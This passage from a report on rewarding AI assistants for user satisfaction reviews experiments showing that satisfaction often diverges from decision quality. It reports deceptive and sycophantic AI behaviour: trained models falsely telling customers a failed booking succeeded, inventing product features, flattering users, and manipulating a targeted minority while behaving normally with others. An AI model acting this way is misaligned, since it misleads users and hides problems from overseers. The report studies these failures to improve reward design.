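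The policy estimates the value of showing support for each item:

*V*(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*)

Here *r*₀ is the chance that an average person gets item *x* wrong alone, and *r*₁ is the chance with the support. The researchers estimated both from earlier participants' decisions. The policy shows support where *V* is highest and never where support is predicted to do harm. Withholding support matters for emails, because the earlier participants were right 79% of the time alone and only 76% with the AI's label.

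With images, people got 80% right when the policy chose whether to show advice and 77% when they chose for themselves. With emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People followed the email advice 96% of the time when they had asked for it and 85% of the time when they hadn't. If they had always followed the policy's advice, they would have got about 85% right.

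Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people value information more when they chose to get it. But people probably also ask for advice when they are unsure, which makes them easier to persuade. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Either way, a model that predicts the benefit of advice from average past behaviour can be wrong about people who receive the advice in a different way.

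### Why these gains carried over more easily

In all these tasks, the developer knew the right answer during training. The training program could compare a predicted decision with that answer instead of relying on a simulated user's opinion, so a policy couldn't earn more reward by being charming. Most conversations with an assistant have no known right answer. In the example at the start, the best rental contract for Maya depended on how likely she was to have to move.

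The exchanges were also very short. A person gave an answer, saw one piece of advice and perhaps changed their mind. If the model predicted this reaction badly, the mistake ended there. In a conversation, an unrealistic reaction leads to an unrealistic next message, and the errors can build up.

Most of the policies also had few choices. Vodrahalli and colleagues' program could adjust only two numbers, and Noti and Chen's could only show advice or withhold it. A language model has far more ways to exploit flaws in a model of the user.

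The people in the tests closely resembled those whose behaviour the researchers had modelled. Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited both groups online and asked them the same questions. The British results suggest that the method works in a second, similar country, but they aren't evidence that it would work for doctors reading scans. Noti and Chen's test was stricter in one respect, because both the participants and the defendants were new. Fine-tuned simulators apply the same idea to conversation, but one collection of chat logs has to represent a far greater variety of people and requests.

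*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a step towards free-text advice. Its simulator learned from about 21,000 human decisions to predict what people will decide after reading a text and a language model's explanation. These predictions are then used to train the explanations. People who read the same text and explanation often decide differently, so a predictor that knew only those two things could match at most 72.9% of the individual decisions in the data. An explanation written for the average reader may therefore still mislead a large minority.

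Even the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, which tested decisions made after a whole conversation, used a list of required product features as its answer key.

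## Do people who like the conversation more also decide better?

People who like the conversation more don't reliably decide better. In several experiments, people preferred one kind of advice but decided no better with it, and sometimes decided worse. Most of the assistants in these experiments were ordinary chatbots or answers that researchers had prepared in advance, not assistants trained on simulated users. But the experiments test an assumption behind every reward based on satisfaction, which is that people like the conversations that help them. If that assumption is wrong, a gain in satisfaction like CollabLLM's could come without better results.

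### Clarifying questions and faulty answers

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, each of 180 people made three decisions from a set of six, which included choosing earbuds, buying a car and planning a trip to New York. Every decision had three parts, each with a firm requirement. Half the participants got an answer straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, then got an answer that followed those preferences. In both groups, one of the three answers met every requirement, and each of the other two broke one requirement.

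In one task, participants needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they would rather install it themselves or have someone do it. For those who chose to do it themselves, the faulty answer recommended an otherwise suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot the mistake by comparing the answer with the requirements, which stayed on screen.

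| Measure | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered to them (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time reading each answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time evaluating each answer | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
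| Faulty answers whose fault the participant named | 38% | 30% |

The effects were small to moderate. Reading time fell by 0.54 standard deviations and evaluation time by 0.42, while acceptance of answers rose by 0.38. Satisfaction rose by about 0.26, judging from the published averages. The difference in how often people named the fault could be due to chance.

The questions made people accept more answers, both correct and faulty. People accepted correct answers 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones without the questions and 24 points more often with them, so the questions did not make them worse at telling the two apart.

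The harm therefore depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Two-thirds of the answers in this experiment were faulty, so for every 100 answers, the questions led people to accept about five more correct ones and nine more faulty ones. If only one answer in ten were faulty and people reacted the same way, they would accept about 13 more correct answers and one more faulty one. A real assistant might also make fewer mistakes after asking questions, but that could not happen in this experiment because the number of faulty answers was fixed.

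Some of the extra acceptance was a real benefit. People who had answered the assistant's questions asked for a different option to suit their tastes after 11% of its responses, compared with 19% in the other group, because the responses they received already reflected what they wanted.

Zheng and colleagues explain the drop in checking with grounding, a theory that people in conversation ask and answer questions partly to establish that they understand each other well enough to continue. When an assistant asks about installation and then uses the reply, that part of the task feels settled. But the assistant may still have missed the deadline, even if it understood the preference.

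People overlooked mistakes more often in the parts of a decision they had been asked about, which supports this explanation. The two questions covered two of the three parts of each decision. People accepted 60% of answers with a mistake in one of those two parts, compared with 43% of answers with a mistake in the third. They also felt less need to double-check than the other group did, although both groups had about the same general trust in the assistant.

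The paragraphs about those two parts also matched the participant's own choices, which may have made those paragraphs look more carefully considered. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of having been asked. The result also had no consequences for participants, and people might check a real lease more carefully. Participants rated their satisfaction before the researchers told them about the faults, just as users of a real assistant often rate it before they discover a mistake.

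### Advice that people preferred but that changed little

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 in real money and decided how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some got no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

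People rated the chatbot higher than the human advisers, by 0.98 standard deviations for being rational, 0.92 for being trustworthy and 0.89 for the quality of its advice. With a difference of 0.9 standard deviations, a randomly chosen person advised by the chatbot would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person advised by a human about 74% of the time.

Donations did not differ significantly. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. The results are still compatible with a modest effect, since the chatbot could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1 compared with no advice.

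The chatbot may have been popular partly because it adapted to the people it advised. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it named a sum, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. It explicitly or implicitly approved of people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. It also wrote about eight times as many words as they did and gave more facts and reasons, which may also have contributed to its popularity.

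The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a larger trial that followed people for longer (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). In it, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had discussed hobbies and received suggestions about them. People followed advice about serious problems almost as readily as advice about minor ones, and 62% of those with the most severe problems said they had followed it.

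Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. It was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04) on a score combining measures of mood, anxiety, depression and life satisfaction.

People who said they had followed the advice rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better. But the difference was just as large in the hobby group. People who are ready to make a change may both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is. Without the hobby group, a researcher could easily have credited the improvement to the chatbot's advice on personal problems.

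### Was there any room to improve?

A defender of AI advice could reply that neither outcome had much room to improve. This is largely right about the donations, because there is no correct amount to give. Someone who keeps the money because they want it may have decided well. The experiment measured whether advice influenced people, but not whether they decided better.

The advice was also unlikely to change average donations much. The chatbot named a sum in 64% of conversations, and its average suggestion was about £6 more than people gave without advice. Even if everyone who heard a figure had donated exactly that amount, average donations would have risen by only about £4.

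The reply is also somewhat convincing for the well-being trial. Participants came from the general population, most of their problems were fairly minor, and they had only one conversation. Good advice about asking for a pay rise might not affect someone's overall mood within three weeks, even if it eventually earns them thousands of pounds. Because the control group also had a pleasant conversation, the trial doesn't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

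These trials therefore don't show that AI advice is useless. But the donation experiment does show that ratings can be poor predictors of outcomes. The difference in ratings, 0.9 standard deviations, is very large for this research, and a developer who saw only the ratings would expect the chatbot to have had much more effect than the human advisers.

### Why agreeable advice gets high ratings

The clearest evidence that people can prefer advice that harms their judgment comes from research on sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

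In one experiment, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. One version of the AI approved of what the participant had done about as often as commercial chatbots do, and the other disapproved. The table gives the differences on scales of 1 to 7.

| Participant's rating | Agreeable AI compared with disapproving AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
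| "I was in the right" | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

In the other two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. The agreeable replies had even larger effects on their judgment. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read an agreeable reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one.

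This may be because agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or address their point of view. Participants often didn't recognise the AI as biased, and some called it objective or fair when it had only repeated their own view.

The experiments had no neutral AI, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So we can't tell how much of the difference came from agreement making people more sure of themselves and how much from disapproval making them less sure. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts participants discussed, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined disputes had a clearer standard, though it was only the majority opinion on Reddit.

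Another part of this research found that 11 AI models approved of people's actions 49% more often than humans did. Maier and colleagues criticise this comparison because most of the human replies came from Reddit, where arguing is normal. However, Cheng and colleagues report similar results with other human comparisons. The donation experiment also supports the finding, because its human advisers were ordinary participants in a private chat and the chatbot still approved of people's plans much more often.

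The two studies differed in what they compared and measured, which may explain why their findings on whether agreeable advice affects behaviour seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and measured mostly intentions. The donation experiment measured a choice about money, and almost none of its advisers openly challenged anyone.

Ratings can also mislead in the opposite direction, by changing when a reply's influence doesn't. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated a reply more highly if they believed a person had written it, but it influenced them no more than the same reply with an AI label. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised advice, cites similar research with radiologists. The radiologists thought less of advice labelled as coming from an AI, but the label didn't change how much they relied on the advice or how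 accurate they were.

### How a satisfaction reward can teach an assistant to please

An assistant doesn't need any intention to flatter in order to learn to do it. A slightly lower rating for bad news is enough.

Suppose an assistant practises on a simulated version of Maya, the tenant from the start of the report, who should choose contract B because of the exit fee in contract A. The assistant tries four replies, and the simulated Maya rates each from 0 to 1. As in the image assistant's training, replies that score above the average of the four become more likely. The ratings are invented.

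| Attempt | Rating right away | Minus average | Average rating after the year | Minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, recommends A, omits the fee | 0.9 | +0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Friendly, explains the fee, recommends B | 0.8 | +0.15 | 0.8 | +0.30 |
| Dry, recommends A, omits the fee | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.3 | −0.20 |
| Dry, explains the fee, recommends B | 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.4 | −0.10 |

With immediate ratings, training mostly rewards friendliness, which is harmless. But a reply that omits the fee is also rated 0.1 higher than one that explains it in the same tone, so over many rounds the assistant learns to leave it out. The later ratings are based on the assumption that half the simulated tenants who chose A have to move, discover the fee and give a rating of 0.1. With these ratings, the friendly, honest reply scores highest.

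In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that this could happen in practice. They trained small language models on simulated user feedback equivalent to a thumbs up or thumbs down. In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Simulated customers disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

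In other tasks, the assistant learned to agree with users and encourage harmful plans, even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement. It learned to recognise these users from what they revealed about themselves, and behaved normally with everyone else. Average results for all users could therefore hide the problem. Filtering the training conversations with an LLM judge helped in some cases, but in others the assistant learned subtler ways to manipulate.

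No people took part, and the researchers had designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The experiments showed what training can do if some users respond this way, but not how many real users do. Later studies provide some evidence from people.

In the shopping experiment from the start of the report, Liang and colleagues compared training on immediate ratings with training on ratings given after the purchase. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the quality of the simulated customers' purchases fell. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two models had it, while the assistant trained on later ratings correctly said that none did.

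Real participants rated the two assistants almost equally at first. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the average rating of the assistant trained on immediate ratings fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5, while the other's stayed almost the same, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% with the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 23% with the other.

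In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated thumbs up or thumbs down during ordinary use. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal decisions, for example by having Claude write every message to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

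Users who went on to send such messages and said they regretted it gave ratings well below average. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief with Claude's encouragement gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed anything wrong. Later ratings can therefore help correct a mistake only if users find out about it.

This study was observational, so it can't show that the risky replies caused the high ratings. People with personal problems may rate conversations more generously, although the pattern was similar across subjects. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations.

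High user ratings don't necessarily lead to a reward that favours harmful replies either. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. A preference model predicts which replies people would prefer and supplies a reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke risky replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the model choose among them. Its choices were about as risky as the average reply, so it didn't push the assistant towards pleasing people at their own expense, but did little to prevent this.

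### When satisfaction is a useful guide

Satisfaction is still somewhat related to results. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people rated faulty answers 0.35 points less useful than correct ones on a seven-point scale, and they accepted correct answers more often whether or not the assistant had asked questions. In the restaurant experiments of 2019, the system whose users reported the most solved problems also got the highest satisfaction rating, and the system whose users reported the fewest got the lowest.

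Whether more satisfied people decide better can also depend on how the assistant was trained. With the shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained on later ratings, participants who were more satisfied right after the conversation had generally made better purchases. The researchers found no significant connection with the assistant trained on immediate ratings. This fits a common problem, that a sign of quality becomes less useful once training has pushed hard to raise it.

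People also get better at judging whether a chatbot is reliable when they learn the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with a chatbot that always argued for the correct answer with some participants and for the wrong one with others. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the reliable chatbot 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time.

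Satisfaction should be most useful where people quickly find out whether the advice worked. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can see within seconds whether it gives an error, while a tenant may not discover an exit fee for six months. In the same experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with a chatbot persuading people, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on satisfaction when people get no feedback.

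There are also good reasons to count satisfaction even when it doesn't improve the decision. Effort and frustration are bad for users in themselves, and people who give up on an assistant don't benefit from its advice, however good it is. Some people also want to talk through a problem without making a decision, and a good conversation may be the whole benefit for them.

In the clarifying-question experiment, people who had answered questions spent about 46 seconds less on each answer, or 77 minutes less per 100 answers, not counting the time it took to answer the questions. If one answer in ten were faulty, they would accept about 1.3 more faulty answers per 100, so they would save roughly an hour for each extra mistake. That trade-off could be sensible when choosing earbuds they can return, but not when signing a year's lease.

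### What a reward for sound decisions would include

The reward should first measure the decision itself, and not just the user's opinion of the conversation. A simple version would be:

*R* = *D* − *cT* + *wS*

*D* is how well the decision serves the user's aims, *T* is the time and effort it takes, and *S* is the user's satisfaction. The weights *c* and *w* set how much *T* and *S* count.

To calculate *D*, the training program needs information that the assistant can't distort. Liang and colleagues express the problem as a difference between two expected values:

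*V*(now) = E[*U* | what the user believes after the conversation]

*V*(later) = E[*U* | what is likely to happen in the world]

*U* is how well the choice turns out for the user. The assistant can raise the first value by making the user too optimistic. A separate program estimates *U* by simulating the consequences of the user's choice, without relying on what the assistant said about the options. The assistant can then raise the reward only by leading the user to a better choice.

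Decisions are easier to judge in simulation than in real life. A real Maya lives through only one year, and luck may make a bad choice look good. A program can simulate many years in which she moves and many in which she stays, then average the results. It can also compare her choice with the contract she rejected, which a real tenant never gets to try. But the program needs the contract's terms and a realistic estimate of how likely she is to move.

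The simulated user must also make mistakes the way people do. If it compares every answer with every requirement, it will reject all the faulty ones, and the assistant will never learn that its questions can make people less careful. The results from Zheng and colleagues could help set the simulated user's error rates. For example, it might accept 39% of faulty answers when the assistant asks nothing and 52% when the assistant asks questions first. An assistant that asked questions would then have to check its answers more carefully to earn the same reward.

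Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants do extra checks on the parts they have asked about. They also suggest prompting people to compare an important recommendation with their requirements. Earlier experiments found that making people think harder could reduce their reliance on bad advice, but people liked it less. An assistant rewarded only for satisfaction would therefore tend to stop giving this kind of help.

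Even a reward that includes decisions can favor an assistant that leads to worse ones if satisfaction has too much weight. In the invented example at the start of the report, tenants made worse decisions with the trained assistant but were more satisfied. If we convert those figures to scores between 0 and 1 and ignore effort, the trained assistant gets the higher reward once *w* is above about 1.4. If the gap in decision quality were only 5 percentage points and the gap in satisfaction stayed the same, that threshold would fall to 0.28.

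A safer rule, similar to the safeguard for empathy in the health coach's training, would use satisfaction only to choose between replies that lead to equally good decisions. The assistant could still learn to be friendly, but it would not be rewarded for failing to mention an exit fee.

Some decisions also affect people outside the conversation. Advice about a quarrel might please the user but damage a friendship, so Cheng and colleagues want developers to consider long-term social outcomes as well as the user's immediate satisfaction. A training program could simulate the other person's side of the dispute, or at least check whether the assistant helped the user consider it.

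The hardest cases are decisions with no correct answer, such as how much to give to charity. Rewarding an assistant for larger donations would impose the developer's values, and rewarding it for agreeing with people would produce flattery. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with people from time to time. For a donation, a researcher could test whether the person understood what the charity would do with the money, then ask a month later whether they would give the same amount again.
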